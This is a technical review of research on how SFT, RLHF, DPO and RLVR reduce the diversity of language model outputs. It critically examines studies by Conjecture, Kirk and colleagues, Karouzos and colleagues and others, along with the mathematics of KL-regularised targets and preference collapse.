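In the post's original title, janus said that this was "due to RLHF", but later added a correction that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated sample answers, which is a form of SFT. The best-known example of the problem therefore came from a model that had not been through RLHF, although RLHF could still have had an indirect effect because some of the sample answers may have come from RLHF models.

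Other researchers at Conjecture followed this up in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). They tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 had gone. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model, davinci, did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. They also tried a story prompt about a lawyer hired by an AI system. janus had been struck by how often the narrator walked out in text-davinci-002's versions, but davinci produced much the same plot. Somebody left in six of its first ten continuations, and three others got stuck repeating a few lines. However, the researchers ran davinci at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

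Both posts rest on a handful of prompts, and the Conjecture researchers said they were not fully sure of their conclusions. A commenter also pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 descend from a newer base model, code-davinci-002, and not from davinci, the baseline. Some of the differences janus saw may therefore come from pretraining. The Conjecture researchers added code-davinci-002 to their comparison after this comment.

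Another commenter, who had used the models to write poetry, thought that text-davinci-003 was the narrowest and that the entropy measurements did not show this. The commenter cited an anecdote that janus had heard from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Christiano's team had once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Next-token entropy may not reveal such a collapse, because the model may still reach the wedding in many ways. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole texts. One of the Conjecture researchers had already tried this and given up, because the distances were large even for similar texts.

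### RLHF compared with SFT

To find out what each stage does, researchers need models whose training they know. Kirk and colleagues trained their own summarisation models, starting from LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model. For SFT they used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and ran PPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.05.

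They also tested *best-of-16*, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This method uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so comparing it with RLHF helps separate the effects of the reward model from those of reinforcement learning. For a second task, instruction following, they used SFT and RLHF models that another group had already trained from the same base model for the AlpacaFarm project.

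The RLHF models gave better answers than the SFT models, both on inputs like those in the training data and on unfamiliar ones. In summarisation, the familiar inputs were Reddit posts and the unfamiliar ones were news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate against the reference summaries on both, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on the news articles by similar amounts, so RLHF did not reduce the drop in performance on unfamiliar inputs.

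In instruction following, RLHF came first and SFT last on all three test sets. All three methods lost about the same amount of performance when moved from familiar instructions to a set taken from various public sources. But RLHF's performance held up much better than SFT's on instructions with several linked steps, such as a request to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF helps most when the inputs differ a lot from the training data, as they usually do for a public chatbot.

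These win rates come from GPT-4, which was checked against human judges on only 100 comparisons. Two people labelled each comparison, and GPT-4 agreed with them 69 to 74 per cent of the time, about as often as human raters agree with one another on this kind of data. But on the 25 news articles in the check, the human labellers preferred the RLHF and SFT summaries to the reference 30 per cent of the time each, while GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries 24 per cent of the time and the SFT ones only 8 per cent. With so few articles this could be chance, but it leaves some doubt about how large RLHF's advantage on news was.

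The difference in variety was much larger. Across 500 posts, with 16 summaries of each, the RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied far less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of base models from Meta. The table gives the average embedding distance between summaries of the same post.

| Size of OPT model | SFT | RLHF |
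|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The gap appears at every model size. Variety of wording fell even more. The adjusted distinct-n score was about 0.8 for every SFT model and between 0.07 and 0.16 for the RLHF models. The measure of logical disagreement fell with RLHF in the OPT models but showed no meaningful difference in the LLaMA models.

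Across-input diversity also fell, though by much less. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were slightly more alike than the SFT model's. On the measures of wording and meaning, best-of-16's across-input diversity was as high as SFT's or higher. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues take the drop as evidence of the kind of collapse janus had described, in which a model drifts towards one style whatever the input. They believe they were the first to show rigorously that RLHF causes it.

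When Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models with different KL penalty weights, heavier penalties made the summaries worse, as expected, but also *lowered* per-input diversity. The penalty should have helped preserve variety, because it keeps the RLHF model close to the more varied SFT model. The Conjecture researchers had used this argument to explain why RLHF might not cause collapse. Kirk and colleagues don't explain why diversity fell. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because with an enormous penalty the best possible model is the SFT model itself, so the finding applies only to the weights they tried and to PPO as they ran it.

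Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but never measured the base model, so their experiment can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Their diversity results also cover only summarisation. In initial tests on instruction following, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF, possibly because the measures suit short texts and the RLHF models wrote longer answers.

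### Following one model family through every stage

Later studies traced the loss of variety to different stages. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models*, traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. *Mind the gap* (2025) found that variety in story writing dropped most steeply at DPO, and *Assessing diversity collapse in reasoning* (2025) pointed to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues, who collected these findings, noticed that none of the studies had separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data. SFT on narrow examples might affect variety quite differently from SFT on broad ones.

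Olmo 3 allows a partial test, because its Think and Instruct lines go through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR with different data. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three stages of Think, three of Instruct and six RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. They used 15 tasks covering summaries, code, maths, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

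| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance between two answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers among 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The Think line lost the most variety, between 78 and 80 per cent, on summaries of BBC news articles, questions that invite common misconceptions, and contested topics.

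Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happens at SFT. Instruct also loses more at SFT than at DPO on average, and DPO causes the larger loss on only six of the 15 tasks, so Karouzos and colleagues overstate the contrast when they describe Instruct as collapsing at DPO. On those six tasks, though, the loss at DPO is very large. When predicting what a program does, for example, Instruct lost 9 per cent of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 63 per cent at DPO.

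The Instruct figure for SFT is also the net result of two rounds of training. The stage started from Think's SFT weights, which had already lost 62 per cent of the diversity. A second round of SFT, on different examples, reduced the total loss to 38 per cent, so SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. On school maths problems, accuracy fell from 92 to 73 per cent, but the distance between *correct* answers rose from 0.060 to 0.098, so new mistakes don't explain all of the regained variety.

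The most likely reason is the training data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated Think's SFT examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who care about variety to avoid training on the outputs of only one or two teacher models. This advice is sensible, but they did not test the effect of varying only the number of teachers. The Instruct examples also left out the written reasoning. Nobody knows how diverse an Instruct model would be if its SFT had started from the base model.

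The final stage, RLVR, had little effect on diversity on average, with some large exceptions. On the school maths problems, DPO had made Instruct's answers more varied, but RLVR then removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity. In the Think line, RLVR slightly increased variety on most tasks, possibly because Think had little variety left to lose by then. These results don't contradict the large drop that Kirk and colleagues found with classical RLHF, because Olmo 3's last stage is RLVR.

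The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity, but most of them hadn't changed much. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the school maths problems on a single attempt, about as many as the base model. The kind of reward mattered a little. The model rewarded for following format instructions kept 99 per cent of the diversity, and the one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88 per cent.

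One RL-Zero model did improve a lot after a longer run of training on code. On its first attempt, it solved two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Its answers were still about as varied overall as the base model's (0.439 against 0.411). Variety among its correct programs fell somewhat, from 0.168 to 0.124 on a measure designed for code. This is only one case, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model considerably without the kind of collapse in variety that SFT produced here.

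Because all the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, the study understates how varied the base model's answers normally are. To check this, Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at its recommended settings. The lower temperature had reduced its embedding distance by 11 per cent, which is small compared with a drop of 62 per cent. They did not run the tuned models at a higher temperature, so there is no direct evidence of how much variety that would restore. They also tested only one model size, and larger models may behave differently.

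### Whether written reasoning causes the loss

The Think models' written reasoning might push every attempt towards the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would go, so that the model had to answer directly. They compared the variety of the final answers alone, with and without the reasoning. Without it, accuracy fell sharply, for example from 93 to 75 per cent on the school maths problems, but the embedding distance there stayed at about 0.05. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the weights and that switching off the reasoning does not reverse it on any task.

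Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summarisation. Without the reasoning, the distance between the final Think model's summaries of a Reddit post doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On the two sets of news articles it rose by 82 and 142 per cent. The summaries also got much worse, with the win rate against the reference summaries falling from 98 to 50 per cent on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Much of the recovered variety may therefore consist of bad summaries, which would fit the general conclusion, but the claim that none came back is wrong.

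### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost variety was only mistakes. To separate the loss of wrong answers from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all answers and among correct answers only. The next table gives both distances for the base model and the final Instruct model on six tasks with checkable answers. The last column divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers to estimate roughly how much of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike.

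| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Basic Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
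| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among programs that didn't work. On IFEval, where a prompt might demand a certain number of paragraphs but leave the content open, the model stopped giving many acceptable answers. The maths tasks fell between the two. They had less variety to lose, since even the base model's correct solutions to a school maths problem amounted to only 1.7 effectively different ones.

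Karouzos and colleagues give similar shares in their text except for MBPP, where they put real narrowing at 38 per cent. Their averages imply 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think, and their comparison of program structure supports these higher figures. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it stayed at 0.59 in Instruct and fell only to 0.53 in Think.

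The HumanEval row may understate the narrowing. A problem counts towards the correct-only average only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, so the base model's average covers fewer and probably easier problems than Instruct's. If easy problems have fewer possible solutions, the base model looks less varied than it is. Another reason for caution is that the paper gives the base model's accuracy on HumanEval as 1.6 per cent in one table and 18 per cent in another.

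### What repeated sampling still gains

The narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent. The six RL-Zero models gained between 22 and 26 points. Instruct rose from 80 to 88 per cent, and Think gained only 0.4 points.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's tiny gain from voting to its near-identical answers, but there was also hardly any room for improvement. A vote can't pick an answer that never appears among the samples, and Think solved only slightly more of these problems in 16 attempts than in one. A fairer test compares models with the same accuracy. On the algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised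 its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without reasoning.

Variety also helps when only one of several attempts has to succeed. On HumanEval, Think solved 88 per cent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81 per cent for Instruct. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98 per cent and Think 96.

On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception, every model was less accurate when voting over several answers than when giving a single answer. Karouzos and colleagues think that collapse amplifies the error because the model settles on the misconception. But voting also lowered the base model's score, from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent, so it can reduce accuracy even without collapse.

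### Better stories, but fewer different ones

The contrast between quality and variety is sharpest in stories. Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 500 story prompts from the WritingPrompts collection and used GPT-4.1 mini to compare each tuned model's stories with the base model's.

| Model | Embedding distance | Effective number of stories in 16 | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
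| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (range of six) | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

The final models beat the base model more than 97 per cent of the time, but their 16 stories included fewer than half as many effectively different ones as the base model's. Most of the gain in win rate and most of the loss of variety came from SFT. The later stages reduced variety further and added little to the win rate, although it was already 93 or 97 per cent after SFT and had little room to rise. The RL-Zero models, which were not rewarded for good writing, did not improve on the base model or lose variety.

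The base model was easy to beat. Its stories differed greatly in meaning but scored only 0.23 for variety of wording, compared with 0.80 for the final Think model. Many of them probably repeated the same phrases, as davinci did at low temperature in Conjecture's test, so the judge may have been comparing competent stories with broken ones.

Nobody can tell how many good stories SFT removed. The maths and code results separate correct answers from wrong ones, but there is no such test for fiction, and Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of all 16 stories regardless of quality. SFT removed little that a reader would miss if most of the base model's unusual stories were incoherent, but if a few of them were good, the tuned models are now much less likely to write them.

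## Why fine-tuning narrows what a model says

The stage comparisons show which stages reduce variety, but not why. Researchers have blamed the reward objective, the tastes of the people who rate answers, the examples used in SFT, the format of chat prompts and the length of RLVR training. Some of these arguments are based on a mathematical optimum, so they explain a real model only if training gets close to that optimum.

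### The target set by the reward and the KL penalty

Suppose that 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.04. A model that only maximises expected reward would still always give the first answer, because giving the second any probability would lower the expected reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that the training objective needs another term to balance the reward.

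In RLHF the usual counterweight is the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, one can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't sum to one, but dividing them by their total $Z$ gives a probability distribution,

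$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the model towards a fixed target, and DPO has the same target because it starts from the same objective.

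The table works this out for three answers. The last column is the effective number of answers (the exponential of the entropy).

| Setting | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Rewards 1.0, 0.8 and 0; β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| Rewards 1.0, 0.8 and 0; β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00002 | 1.3 |
| Rewards 1.0, 1.0 and 0; β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
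| Rewards 1.0, 1.0 and 0; β = 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.00001 | 1.9 |

In the second and third rows, B is nearly as good as A. At $\beta = 1$, the target mostly moves probability from the bad answer to A. At $\beta = 0.1$, it also removes most of B's probability, because a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favour of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

### How narrow the target usually is

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that under common settings the target distribution itself has little variety, so even perfect training would end in collapse. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities in the target is $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. With a gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe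 as common, the higher-reward answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

Classical RLHF often uses a heavier penalty, but the target can still be very narrow. Kirk and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05. Suppose the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale and two answers start out equally likely. If 55 per cent of people prefer one answer, it should end up about 55 times as likely as the other. If 73 per cent prefer it, the ratio is about 436 million.

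When the better answer is less likely under the reference model, $\beta$ determines which answer the trained model gives more often. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with a fairly likely answer that had a reward of 0.75 and a less likely one that had a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the better answer becomes the more likely one when $\beta$ falls below about 0.132, and in their simulations the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10. The formula therefore works in small problems where training can reach the optimum.

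*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because $\pi^*$ gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. This is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. In the third row of the table, answer C has a probability of 0.00002, so a user who asks 16 times will almost certainly never see it.

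Another dispute concerns the direction of the penalty. The usual *reverse* KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, has a reputation for concentrating on a few options, while the *forward* KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, has a reputation for covering all of them. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this choice as a neglected way to stop RLVR from lowering pass@k. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the forward penalty has a different target,

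$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and that this target can be just as narrow. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best option takes nearly all the probability under a forward penalty too, once the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$.

Both sides are partly right about the three answers above, which have rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the forward penalty gives them probabilities of 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, only slightly more spread out than under the reverse penalty. At $\beta = 0.01$, both targets give A more than 98 per cent, but B keeps 1.5 per cent under the forward penalty, compared with about one in a billion under the reverse penalty. The difference would be hard to notice in a single sample, but 256 samples would almost certainly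 include B under the forward penalty and almost never under the reverse penalty.

### Whether training reaches the target

A larger penalty weight $\beta$ should give a wider target distribution, but Kirk and colleagues found less variety with larger values of $\beta$. This suggests that real training runs don't simply follow the formula.

The other result comes from GX-Chen and colleagues, who used a reward model to train a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters on real user prompts, then tested it on creative questions. Two standard algorithms raised the average reward from 10.9 to between 14.8 and 15.6. The embedding distance between answers fell only from 0.220 to about 0.19, and variety of wording rose. The number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, which is within the margin of error. The loss of variety was much smaller than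 a target with one dominant answer would imply, probably because training stopped long before the model reached that target. The starting model had also already been through post-training, so it may have had less variety to lose.

### Answers that are equally good

In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then the same for all of them, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

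In the last two rows of the table, A and B keep their original ratio of 5:3 whatever the value of $\beta$. The objective never evens out the probabilities of good answers. If the reference model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, the ideal RLVR model does too.

The phrase "designed to mode collapse" overstates this. A target that preserves the ratio among correct answers removes wrong answers without further narrowing the choice among correct ones. GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless found severe narrowing when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which was likelier before training, and the formula could explain these if the starting ratio was already extreme. It can't explain a run that settled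 on 2, because under the formula the less likely number should never overtake the other.

The course of training can explain both outcomes. In a toy model with one adjustable score per answer and no KL penalty, each gradient step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more common of two correct answers gains more. If answers A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and only A and B are correct, the split between A and B is 78 to 21 by the time 99 per cent of answers are correct, and 90 to 10 at 99.9 per cent. A real model learns from a limited number of samples, so chance could also put the rarer answer ahead, and the same process would then favour it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL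 penalty "merely opposes".

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to another cause, which arises when a model can't represent its target exactly. Suppose a model can either give A and B in the original ratio and be right 97 per cent of the time, or give only A and be right 99 per cent. With the same reference probabilities, the second option scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.04, because the small gain in accuracy then outweighs the loss of a whole class of correct answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, and nobody knows how often this trade-off arises in real language models.

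But the target matters in practice. When GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward for the rarer correct answer just enough to offset its lower probability under the reference model, many runs of the 1-or-2 test produced both numbers about equally often.

### Preference collapse

For Xiao and colleagues, the ideal model's answers match the distribution of people's preferences. If 70 per cent of people prefer apples to oranges, the model should recommend apples 70 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each answer should therefore be proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. The RLHF target instead divides the reward by $\beta$ and multiplies the exponential by the reference model's probability for that answer.

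Either difference can make a minority preference rarer in the model's answers. If the reference model favours apples 80 to 20, the target recommends apples 90 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$, and recommends oranges only about once in 19,000 answers at $\beta = 0.1$. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They stress that it can happen even when the reward model captures everyone's preferences perfectly, because the target is the same. Stopping training early may reduce the bias, but training still moves the model towards a biased target.

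To remove the bias, they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The same derivation as above then gives probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$. Because this formula doesn't depend on how likely a text was originally, they had to restrict it to responses that resemble natural language. They measured how far each trained model was from the preferences implied by its reward model. Compared with standard RLHF, the distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This supports their diagnosis, but more than half of the mismatch remained in both models.

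Whether a model should reproduce a split in people's preferences depends on why they disagree. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, as Xiao and colleagues point out. But some disagreement among raters comes from carelessness or error. If 30 per cent of raters picked a wrong answer to a factual question, nobody would want the model to give that answer 30 per cent of the time.

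### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the human preferences behind the reward are already biased, because people like text that feels familiar. They call this *typicality bias*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge statements truer when they are easy to process. A rater comparing two equally good jokes may therefore pick the more conventional one.

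They use the log-probability of a text under the base model as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which is simply $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Combined with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already in the formula, the result is

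$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ raises the reference distribution to a power above one. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that training builds it into the weights. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the power is 6.7. Three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would then have probabilities of 0.966, 0.032 and 0.002. Without the bias, their probabilities would not change. Typicality therefore works as a tie-breaker, and it matters most for jokes, stories and other tasks where many answers are about equally good.

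The evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, across 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

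This establishes the correlation fairly firmly, but it is less certain that the correlation leads to mode collapse. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to the clearer, more relevant one, so part of the estimated bias could be a preference for better writing. The value 0.57 also can't be used directly in the formula, as in the example above, because helpfulness ratings and RLHF rewards are on different scales.

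A further problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of $n$ tokens is $1 + \alpha/(\beta n)$. For 100 tokens, the exponent would be 1.057 instead of 6.7. Because the probabilities of long texts often differ by enormous factors, typicality would still break ties, but far less strongly.

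### What SFT copies and what it erases

SFT uses neither rewards nor preferences, so its narrowing needs a different explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT minimises the forward KL, which tends to spread probability over everything in the target distribution. This makes the narrowing more puzzling, especially since pretraining uses the same loss and produces a varied model.

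Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows what a model says because an SFT dataset usually contains one answer per prompt, whereas pretraining documents that begin in similar ways continue differently. The loss on a prompt is then lowest when the model gives that one answer a probability of 1. If the only example poem about bread rhymes "crust" with "dust", nothing in the data shows that "trust" would have been just as good.

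At each training step, cross-entropy raises the score of the demonstrated token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. If the base model gives three possible continuations probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the demonstration uses the third, the first continuation's score falls the most. In pretraining, other documents would raise it again.

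Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, divide the loss of diversity into two parts. *Ignorance* is a failure to learn the rarer patterns in the SFT data because the model overfits to the dominant ones. For example, if nine in ten demonstrations are numbered lists and one in ten is a letter, a model that almost never writes letters shows ignorance. *Forgetting* is the loss of possibilities the model learned in pretraining but that are absent from the SFT data. If the base model could write dialogues and the demonstrations include none, a fine-tuned model that can no longer write them shows forgetting.

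Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned nine models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Three of these, OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B, had only been pretrained, so they allow a cleaner test of SFT than models whose earlier post-training is unknown. For general training, they used UltraFeedback and Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. For the mathematical models, they used 100,000 worked maths problems. They report that output became narrower after SFT across this range. To save memory, they trained small add-on matrices on top of a compressed model, so the size of the effect may differ from that of full fine-tuning.

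To test their explanation, they changed the loss in two ways. The first targets ignorance by multiplying the loss on each token by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the correct token. With $\gamma = 2$, a token at 90 per cent keeps a hundredth of its normal loss and one at 10 per cent keeps about four fifths, so training concentrates on patterns the model hasn't learned yet. The second is meant to limit forgetting. It applies the loss to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, so the copy can fit the demonstrations while the model itself stays less certain.

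Klypa and Cherednichenko report that the combined loss increases diversity while keeping answers good. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a loss that discourages high confidence should increase diversity regardless of what reduced it.

### Chat templates

Developers wrap each request to a chat model in a *template*, a fixed layout of special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself narrows output in *The Price of Format* by giving five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with and without it, leaving the weights unchanged. When they asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times, the instruction alone produced stories about sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the full template produced overwhelmingly science stories.

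Across nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story endings, the average embedding distance rose from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. It rose from 0.39 to 0.56 for a Tulu 3 model that had been through SFT but no preference training, so the effect doesn't require RLHF or DPO. The effect also appeared at every size of Qwen3 that Yun and colleagues tested and persisted at high temperatures.

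Yun and colleagues then altered parts of the template. Replacing its special tokens with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Removing them but keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased it more, but the output was still much less varied than with the bare instruction. The template also lowered the entropy of the first tokens of an answer. They conclude that the layout cues the style of the fine-tuning answers because the model saw it before every one of them.

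This complicates Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the loss of variety is in the weights, because the same weights can evidently produce more or less varied output depending on the prompt. Similarly, janus got a flatter distribution of numbers with a prompt that looked like a Python session. SFT may narrow a model's output mainly in the setting where the model was trained.

Some of the extra variety may be useless, however. Without a template, a model may continue the instruction like a document instead of answering it, and such failures count as diversity when it is measured by embedding distance. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one model with several formats, keeping the same format in training and use mattered for school maths and for following format instructions, but made little difference on general knowledge questions.

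### RLVR on problems the model can already solve

In the toy model of two equally correct answers, the output keeps narrowing for as long as training continues, even when accuracy can hardly improve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show the effect of this on a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of competition maths problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem on each pass. The share of problems the model got right in at least seven of the eight attempts rose from 16 to 64 per cent, so most of the later training was on problems it already solved every time or nearly every time.

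After the fifth pass, the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69 to 77 per cent, but accuracy on held-out problems levelled off at about 72 per cent. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 37.3 to only 37.7 per cent and lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

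Chen and colleagues argue that the waste starts much earlier if the aim is a high pass@256. The benefit of a small increase in a problem's success rate $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

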